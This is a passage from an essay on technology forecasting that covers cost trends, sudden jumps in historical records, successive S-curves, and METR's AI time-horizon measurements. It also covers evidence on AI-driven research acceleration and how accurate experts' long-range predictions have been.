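The collection itself was also selective. The records came from published studies, and many of the chemical ones came from a single 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. Products that failed early rarely leave long cost records. Lafond and colleagues warn that their closely related collection probably has a strong sample bias.

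A more basic limit is that the data cover only products that already existed. Messenger RNA vaccines had no cost record to extend in 2005, and fusion power stations still have none. The study therefore does not measure how accurately people can predict when a technology will first succeed. Costs may also not reflect changes in performance, such as when processor clock speeds stopped rising, or changes in quality. For example, the data do not adjust for the great improvement in television sets over the decades. Farmer and Lafond expect better data to make the forecasts more accurate.

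### Predicting a slowdown too early

Some forecasters try to avoid naive extrapolation by assuming that fast growth will soon level off. All exponential growth ends eventually, but the forecaster still has to say when. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of solar power, using a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra. Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projected that the amount of solar power added annually would level off or even fall slightly, but it kept growing.

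This kind of mistake compounds quickly. Suppose a forecaster expects yearly installations to stay flat, but they grow by 30% a year. After five years, yearly installations are 3.7 times the forecast, and the total added over those years is more than twice the forecast. If the forecaster then predicts a flat line from the new level, the next forecast will fail in the same way.

Lafond and colleagues note that most writers on the subject, like the agency, expected a slowdown, for plausible reasons such as the difficulty of storing solar power for use at night. The agency also presents its main scenarios as the consequences of particular policies, not as predictions. But forecasters can learn from repeated errors in the same direction, and anyone who had compared five old editions with what followed would have had good reason to raise the next forecast. Astral Codex Ten finds a similar pattern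 in United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline easing.

Simple extrapolation has also done badly on solar power. Farmer and Lafond extended its growth and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with one of the International Energy Agency's more optimistic scenarios, in which solar panels supply 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar power produced about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of its total energy, so the extrapolation will be far too high. The agency's scenario will probably be far too low, since solar power's share of electricity had doubled in about three years and needs just over one more doubling to reach 16%. Farmer and Lafond had cautioned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend.

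Forecasters have better grounds for predicting a plateau when they can say what will cause it. The airspeed record has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976. Astral Codex Ten argues that a good engineer could have worked out the engines' limit, and that a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop something faster. Critics of the agency's solar forecasts could ask which limit the industry was about to reach and why it would reach it that year.

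### Sudden jumps

Farmer and Lafond found little sign that extreme errors were more common than ordinary noise would produce, so sudden leaps seem to be rare in cost records. They may be more common in other measures. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden leaps in many kinds of technology to judge whether AI might make one.

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggested developments, partly by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then looked for usable data on measures that each development might have affected. This produced a non-random sample of 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

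The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new machine reached 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress.

By this measure, AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century. Many came from sparse or erratic data, where a point far from the expected line is not very surprising. The researchers judged that 14 of the century-sized jumps were clear departures from an established trend. These 14 came from ten events, because some events caused a jump in more than one trend.

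| Event | Date | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
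| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Yttrium copper-oxide ceramic | 1987 | Temperature of superconductivity | 140 |

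*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) discusses what might have caused each discontinuity. In at least two cases, a technology had improved gradually until it crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners of the day, but it could not cross an ocean, so it had no effect on the transatlantic speed record. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, and the record jumped sixteen years later, when one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping and was about four times as fast as a ship.

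The intercontinental missile is a stricter example. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can travel far only if it starts very fast. Grace calculates that it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest earlier transatlantic aircraft in the data had reached 288 knots, so any missile that made the crossing in the 1950s was bound to cause a huge jump in the speed record. Grace points out that a forecaster could have predicted this from the separate trend in rocket speed, but not from the transatlantic record alone.

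Nuclear weapons and the copper-oxide ceramic drew on discoveries in basic physics that few people had expected. Over roughly a thousand years, earlier explosives went from about half the power of TNT to about twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They needed a minimum mass of fuel to work at all, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. In *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argues that people give the physics too much credit, since engineers also had to scale up the production of uranium and plutonium. Another replies that anyone can make a break in a trend look gradual by choosing a convenient measure and period.

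Some of the other jumps may owe more to people's priorities than to technical progress. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from about 75 miles away, and gave up accuracy and explosive power to get the range. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money carrying passengers, and its next owners used it to lay the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Cyrus Field had led five attempts to lay a cable, and Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic messages forward by years.

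The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper. Sixteen of the 38 trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the rest. One extravagant object can set a size record but has little effect on the average cost of a product that many companies make. This may be why AI Impacts found many more jumps than Farmer and Lafond did.

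Measuring jumps in years also makes them look larger in fields that had been moving slowly. If a cost falls by 2% a year, a century of progress is roughly a sevenfold reduction, which one good invention might achieve. At the historical rate for transistors, a century of progress would reduce the cost by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. A field improving that fast can hardly have a century-sized jump, although it can still have a surprising one. The size of a jump also depends on which curve is extrapolated. Warships had been growing in size at an increasing rate before the *Great Eastern*, and extending that acceleration cuts the ship's lead from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

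Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one clear jump worth a century or more of progress. AI Impacts treats this share as a rough upper limit for similar technologies, because its researchers sought out trends with jumps. The average trend had about 0.001 such jumps a year, which would mean about a 3% chance of one over 30 years. Despite how the trends were chosen, that figure may be too low for modern technology, because some of the records cover thousands of years in which little happened, and most of the jumps came after 1800.

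Several developments that people remember as revolutions caused no jump of even ten years' worth of progress in the measures studied. Penicillin caused no such jump in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly, and AlexNet caused none in image recognition. Particle accelerators and the capacity of transatlantic cables improved smoothly.

Progress often speeds up after a jump. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She suggests that anyone who sees a jump should expect more fast progress, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Her cases include exceptions. The Egyptians built four more record-breaking pyramids within about a century of Djoser's, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. By many measures, the *Great Eastern* remained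 the largest ship ever built for about forty years.

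## How can progress look steady when discoveries are irregular?

Most of the costs that Farmer and Lafond studied fell fairly smoothly for decades, although the histories of fission, superconductors and neural networks are full of stalls and surprises. Irregular discoveries can still produce a smooth trend if a new technology takes over whenever an old one nears its limit, or if people put in more effort as each further gain gets harder. Either mechanism can stop, and it is hard to predict when from the trend line alone.

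### Engines and the airspeed record

The world airspeed record is a simple example of successive S-curves. According to Astral Codex Ten, the record rose through three or four generations of engine, and engineers improved each one until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Deperdussin | Piston engine and propeller | 204 |
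| 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston engine and propeller | 709 |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston engine and propeller | 755 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Turbojet | 976 |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Turbojet | 1,822 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Turbojet, partly ramjet at high speed | 3,332 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Turbojet, partly ramjet at high speed | 3,530 |

A propeller's tips move faster than the aircraft it pulls. As they approach the speed of sound, shock waves form and the propeller loses thrust. In 1989 a modified piston aircraft reached 850 km/h, only 13% faster than the record from fifty years earlier. Turbojets have no propeller, but at around three times the speed of sound the incoming air gets so hot that the engine can add little more heat without damaging its turbine. The last two aircraft in the table partly avoided this by sending some of the air around the engine's core,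 much as in a ramjet, which uses forward speed to compress air.

The airspeed record doubled about every 13 years between 1913 and 1965. Extending that trend to 2026 gives roughly 88,000 km/h, about three times the speed of a satellite in low orbit. The actual record has not changed since 1976.

Someone who looked at the engines as well as the speeds would have made better forecasts. When propellers were reaching their limit, their successor already existed. Frank Whittle had patented a turbojet in 1930, and a German jet flew in August 1939, four months after the last propeller record in the table. In 1976 the only faster candidate to succeed the jet was the rocket plane. The X-15 had reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but a bomber had to carry it into the air and its engine ran for only a minute or two.

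### Rising effort

A single technology can also improve steadily if people keep working harder on it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the rate of progress into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The density of transistors on computer chips grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Each researcher's contribution to growth therefore fell by almost 7% a year, or by half every ten years.

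In their model, productivity falls as the technology advances:

growth rate = *a* × *S* / *A*^*β*

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of the technology and *a* is a constant. For the growth rate to stay constant, *S* has to rise as fast as *A*^*β*, so effort must grow at *β* times the growth rate of the technology. In the chip data, *β* is about 0.2, so 35% annual growth in density requires about 7% more effort each year. If chipmakers had stopped increasing their effort, density would still have improved, but its growth rate would have halved in about 14 years.

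Some of this regularity was deliberate. From the 1990s, the chip industry published shared roadmaps that set dates for each new generation of chips, and companies spent what was needed to meet them. Forecasters could rely on Moore's law partly because the industry used it as a plan.

Drug companies also increased their spending greatly, but got far fewer new drugs for each dollar. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, counted the new drugs that American regulators approved for each billion dollars of research spending. After adjusting for inflation, they found that the number had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of roughly 80-fold. They called this "Eroom's law", after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. They suggested that the causes included stricter regulators and the need for each new drug to improve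 on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones.

The number of drugs approved per year changed much less than the number per dollar, so a forecaster who extended only the yearly count would have missed the rising cost of maintaining it. Scannell and other researchers reported in 2020 that drugs per dollar had stopped falling and begun to rise after about 2010, which no one would have expected from sixty years of data.

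### Pretraining and reasoning models

AI developers have increased their effort enormously, and the main source of progress may also have changed. In *pretraining*, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Further training then makes it more useful. Up to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, much of the improvement came from larger pretraining runs.

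In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Two days later, Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered that "there is no wall".

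There were reasons to expect smaller gains. A language model's error falls as a power law in the amount of computation used to train it, so each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying that amount again. The supply of good text is also limited. In December 2024 Sutskever compared it to a fossil fuel, because there is only one internet.

OpenAI had already released a successor of sorts on 12 September 2024, two months before the press reports. This was o1-preview, the first *reasoning model*. OpenAI trained it by having it work through problems in many steps and rewarding approaches that led to correct answers. On a mathematics exam for strong American school students, the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI found that o1 improved both with more of this training and with more time to think about each question.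 Researchers had already shown in 2022 that models did better when they wrote out intermediate steps.

The claim that pretraining had plateaued remains disputed. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining for much of the improvement and said he saw no walls ahead. He had an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of pretraining from that of later stages. Perplexity, the text-prediction score that Yudkowsky and Soares used as an example, would help separate them. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published its base models' perplexity over time and proposed it as a way to track progress.

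### A product of S-curves

The best-known trend in AI capabilities comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run each model on the same tasks several times, and fit a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

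Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that this trend may be two S-curves in succession. They took 15 leading models from METR's data, released between February 2019 and November 2025, and proposed that

horizon = *γ*₁ × base × (1 + *γ*₂ × reasoning)

where *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants, and the base and reasoning components each follow an S-curve over time. The components multiply because reasoning training needs a strong base model to work on and greatly increases what that model can do.

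Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler case, the product of *k* identical S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced. The main idea takes only a few steps. Let *σ* be the standard S-curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts, and the logarithm of *σ* rises at a rate of 1 − *σ*. The growth rate of the whole product is therefore

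(1 − *σ*₁) + (1 − *σ*₂) + … + (1 − *σ*ₖ)

Each term is close to 1 long before its component's inflection point, exactly 1/2 at the inflection point, and close to 0 long after it. So the growth rate is roughly the number of components that have not yet flattened. If three components have inflection points at times 10, 20 and 30, the growth rate is about 3 until time 10, then about 2 until time 20, then about 1 until time 30, and almost 0 after that.

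With a fixed set of components, the growth rate can only fall. It stays steady only if new components start growing as fast as old ones flatten. In the formula for the horizon, a component that does not exist yet multiplies the horizon by 1, and a finished one multiplies it by some fixed amount. If reasoning eventually multiplies it by ten, that adds 3.3 doublings, enough to sustain a doubling every seven months for just under two years. After that, continuing the trend would require another discovery of the same size or several smaller ones.

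In the model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data, the base component passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, the same month as the press reports about pretraining. The reasoning component was due to pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026. The fitted model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. A single S-curve they also fitted to the horizons had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

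They acknowledge the weaknesses of this analysis. They judged every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than an exponential. They also assumed that the components multiply, and left out other possible components such as better training data. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are, but in their abstract they make the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth.

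The single S-curve has a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential (27 compared with 340), but this is weak evidence about the first five years of the trend. Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the newest models, which have the longest horizons. A 10% miss on a 170-minute horizon adds 289 to the squared errors, compared with 0.25 for the same miss on a 5-minute horizon.

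### What METR measured next

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so METR's data give a rough estimate of where the single curve would level off. On the tasks used at the time, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 had 138 minutes that August. A curve between the two passes through about 115 minutes at the inflection point in early June, so it would level off a little below four hours.

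Claude Opus 4.5 had arguably passed that ceiling before the paper appeared. Anthropic released it five days after the last model in the paper's data, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the same tasks, though with an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Even the low end of that interval is above the ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR then estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

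Astral Codex Ten puts the paper first in its list of plateaus that people predicted too early. This criticism is fair for the single curve, but the two-part model is harder to judge because it was not due to level off until the summer of 2026. Its forecasts were still too low before then. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes in November 2025 would give only about six hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 was probably well past that in February 2026. METR's original exponential was too low by the same comparison. METR had also revised its tasks by then, so the old and new values are not strictly comparable.

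The two forecasts diverge quickly after July 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. This is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026, at least on tasks a computer can check.

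These dates were wrong, but that doesn't undermine the model's arithmetic. Growth may have continued because a new component took over, or because the reasoning component had more room to grow than the early data suggested. But anyone can explain continued growth afterwards by adding another S-curve, so the model is testable only when forecasters say in advance which components they are counting and how they will measure each one.

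### Did progress speed up?

METR recalculated its trend in January 2026 after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228. The doubling time depends strongly on where the trend starts.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is almost the same in both columns partly because METR reused its old values for the models before GPT-4. The other rows show that the choice of tasks matters too. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their mix of difficulty. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, and its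 later fit gives a doubling time of about 129 days (interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one scale by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

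The index and METR's time horizon agree well on the rate of progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every seven and a half months, which is close to METR's long-run trend. At 15 points a year, it would double every four months, which is close to METR's more recent trend. The agreement is only partly independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that appear in both sets of data.

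The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, although Epoch dates the change of pace to a few months before o1-preview. If overall progress is a product of S-curves, it speeds up when a new component starts growing before the old ones have flattened. The speedup would then suggest that pretraining was still contributing after 2024, or that reasoning alone contributed more than pretraining had.

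### Why the horizon is hard to read

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and few are left. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data put hardly any upper limit on its horizon. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. In June, METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol included three values too far apart to reconcile, and METR did not regard its figures as robust.

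Errors in the human times matter less for the doubling time than for the horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the slope of the trend stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. One untested source of bias is that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the longer times too short relative to the others and change the doubling time.

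*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines whether equal steps on METR's chart represent equal gains. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this line with a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range it was close to straight. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

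Their method also predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, by all 12 scores they used. The advantage was largest for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 period.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. But we cannot tell from the present tasks how quickly difficulty rises with length for tasks longer than a day. The same steady growth in ability could produce a sudden leap in hours if difficulty rises slowly, or hardly any change if it rises steeply.

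METR's tasks may also not resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of human testers is small and unrepresentative. METR had already pointed out that a computer can score every task, and that few tasks punish mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

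Companies have begun to publish results from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates from such data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, more than 30 times shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. He also finds that this task length grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than those extrapolations imply.

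The choice of success rate explains a good deal of the difference between these two accounts. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a rough estimate for each month:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 130 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 80% values are less certain because they lie far outside the range of the two groups. The mix of tasks may also have changed over the seven months. Still, two forecasters using the same company's records could disagree about whether progress was fast.

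### Is rising effort behind the recent acceleration?

If AI systems can do part of the research, effort can grow much faster than the number of researchers. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for signs of this. Scores for Anthropic's models on its own version of Epoch's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

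Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also warned that the index relies on easily checked tasks, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

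In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but he argues that adding unreleased internal models rules this out. A jump and an acceleration can look much the same for several months, but they lead to very different forecasts.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam, who adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. Their finding may be compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If Imas and Garicano are right, the acceleration is closer to the chip industry's experience, and it will last only as long as Anthropic can keep increasing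 its spending so quickly.

### Many small gains or a few large ones

Many small discoveries average out, as in Kurzweil's comparison with a gas, but a few large ones do not. How steady AI progress is therefore depends partly on whether *algorithmic progress* (better methods that need less computation for the same performance) comes mostly from many small improvements or a few large ones.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That figure is an average, so it does not show how evenly the gains arrived.

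The NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition, is an example of small gains. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on the same eight graphics processors. In about a year from mid-2024, they cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes through about twenty successive records, each of which reduced the time by roughly an eighth on average. Several changes made a larger difference, but none accounts for most of the improvement.

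Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a different conclusion about the field as a whole. They started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others in the literature for less than another factor of 10. Together that is less than a factor of 100, which leaves more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

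Researchers explained most of the gain in AI training efficiency by training models of different sizes. Many innovations gave about the same advantage at every size, but the transformer's advantage over the older word-by-word networks grew with computing power. Allowing for this, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to the transformer. The exact share is uncertain because they extrapolated the transformer's advantage from small experiments to much larger models.

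A single discovery of this kind can produce years of smooth progress. Suppose a new method's advantage over the old one grows as a power of computing power:

advantage = (*C* / *C*₀)^*p*

Here *C* is the computing power used in training and *C*₀ is the level at which the two methods are equally good. If *C* grows by a constant factor every year, the advantage also grows by a constant factor. If *p* is 1/2 and computing power quadruples each year, the advantage doubles each year without any further discovery. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be the transformer's advantage growing with scale.

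If Gundlach and colleagues are right, measured algorithmic progress will slow when developers can no longer afford to increase computing power so quickly, even if researchers keep having ideas at the same rate. In that case, forecasters can't safely treat computing power and better algorithms as separate sources of progress, as they often do, and assume that one could continue if the other slowed.

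## Can experts or AI models foresee breakthroughs?

Trend lines can't predict individual breakthroughs like the transformer. Specialists might do better, because they know which problems in their field look close to a solution, and so might AI models trained on much of the scientific literature. Researchers have scored forecasts by both, and the scores depend heavily on what is being forecast: whether something will exist, when it will appear, how it will work, or which subjects scientists will soon be writing about.

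### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards, that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) had collected from the literature. Of these, 95 were about when human-level AI would arrive. To compare them, Armstrong converted each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the prediction was a survey.

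In a set of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, the dates often differed by fifty years or more. The most common answer was about twenty years away, and 34 of the predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen had already failed by 2012, and the gap between prediction and predicted date was about as long for these as for the others. One common explanation is that a date twenty years off is near enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass anyone if it proves wrong. The clustering is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because an honest forecaster who thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in any year will always name a date the same distance ahead.

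Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 had named a date within five years of their expected death.

The best-known claim in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this claim to a mistake in how the two had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, explained that the false result came from a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. The count of 34 in 95 still stands because it does not depend on who was an expert.

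Armstrong and Sotala's reasons for expecting poor judgement also hold, since they come from research on experts in other fields. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break a problem into parts and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades, and the event will happen only once. Armstrong and Sotala suggest that forecasters divide the problem up and practise on related questions that they can check.

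Published predictions are also a skewed sample, because people with a dramatic date in mind are more likely to publish a prediction. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported the 1972 survey that asked computer scientists how long human-level AI would take. He saw no objective basis for predicting the field's progress, so he could only record samples of opinion.

The median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that almost all later surveys had shorter medians, usually 30 to 40 years. She counts 63 answers in Michie's survey, while the database contains only eleven other predictions from before 1980. The early researchers' reputation for wild optimism therefore comes from a few people. However, the survey seems to have offered only about five possible answers, so someone who thought 35 years might have chosen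 50. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also notes that Michie's article gives little detail about how the poll was run.

### Long-range technology forecasts

Most technology forecasts look only a few years ahead, so researchers have had few chances to score longer ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020. The statements came from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. One was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many targets on the ground.

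Ten senior US Army scientists then rated the statements in their own fields, from 0 for false to 1 for entirely true. A technology counted if someone in any developed country had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale or started using one. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, communications and computing averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. An earlier study, cited by Kott and Perconti, found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967. Its author suggested that computers and communications were easier to forecast because they were already following steady trends in 1967.

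The scores are very different when forecasters also have to get the date right. The table compares the military forecasts with three earlier studies that Kott and Perconti cite.

| Subject | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military technology | 20–29 | It existed by 2020 | 76% |
| Mental health care | 30 | It happened, or did not, as predicted | 72% |
| Computers and communications | 33 | Reviewer's judgement | About 80% |
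| Other technology, same study | 33 | Reviewer's judgement | Under 50% |
| Technology events | Up to 10 | It happened near the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Technology events | 11 or more | It happened near the predicted year | 14% |

In the last study, "near" meant within 30% of the forecast's length. An event predicted in 1990 for 2010 had to happen between 2004 and 2016. If it happened in 1998, the forecast failed, but the military study would have counted it as a success. The choice of forecasts differed too, but the stricter test probably explains much of the gap between 14% and 76%.

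A score of 0.76 is hard to interpret without knowing what a cautious guesser would have scored. Some of the 81 statements were safe bets, such as a guided mortar round. Others contradicted each other, such as the forecasts that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aircraft and that no ground or air platform would have one. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, left out statements too vague to judge, and themselves settled disagreements among the raters. Both helped run the Army's research laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending.

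Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 without anyone predicting them. For anyone interested in breakthroughs, this is the biggest omission, because a forecaster who named only the obvious developments and missed every surprise could have scored 100%.

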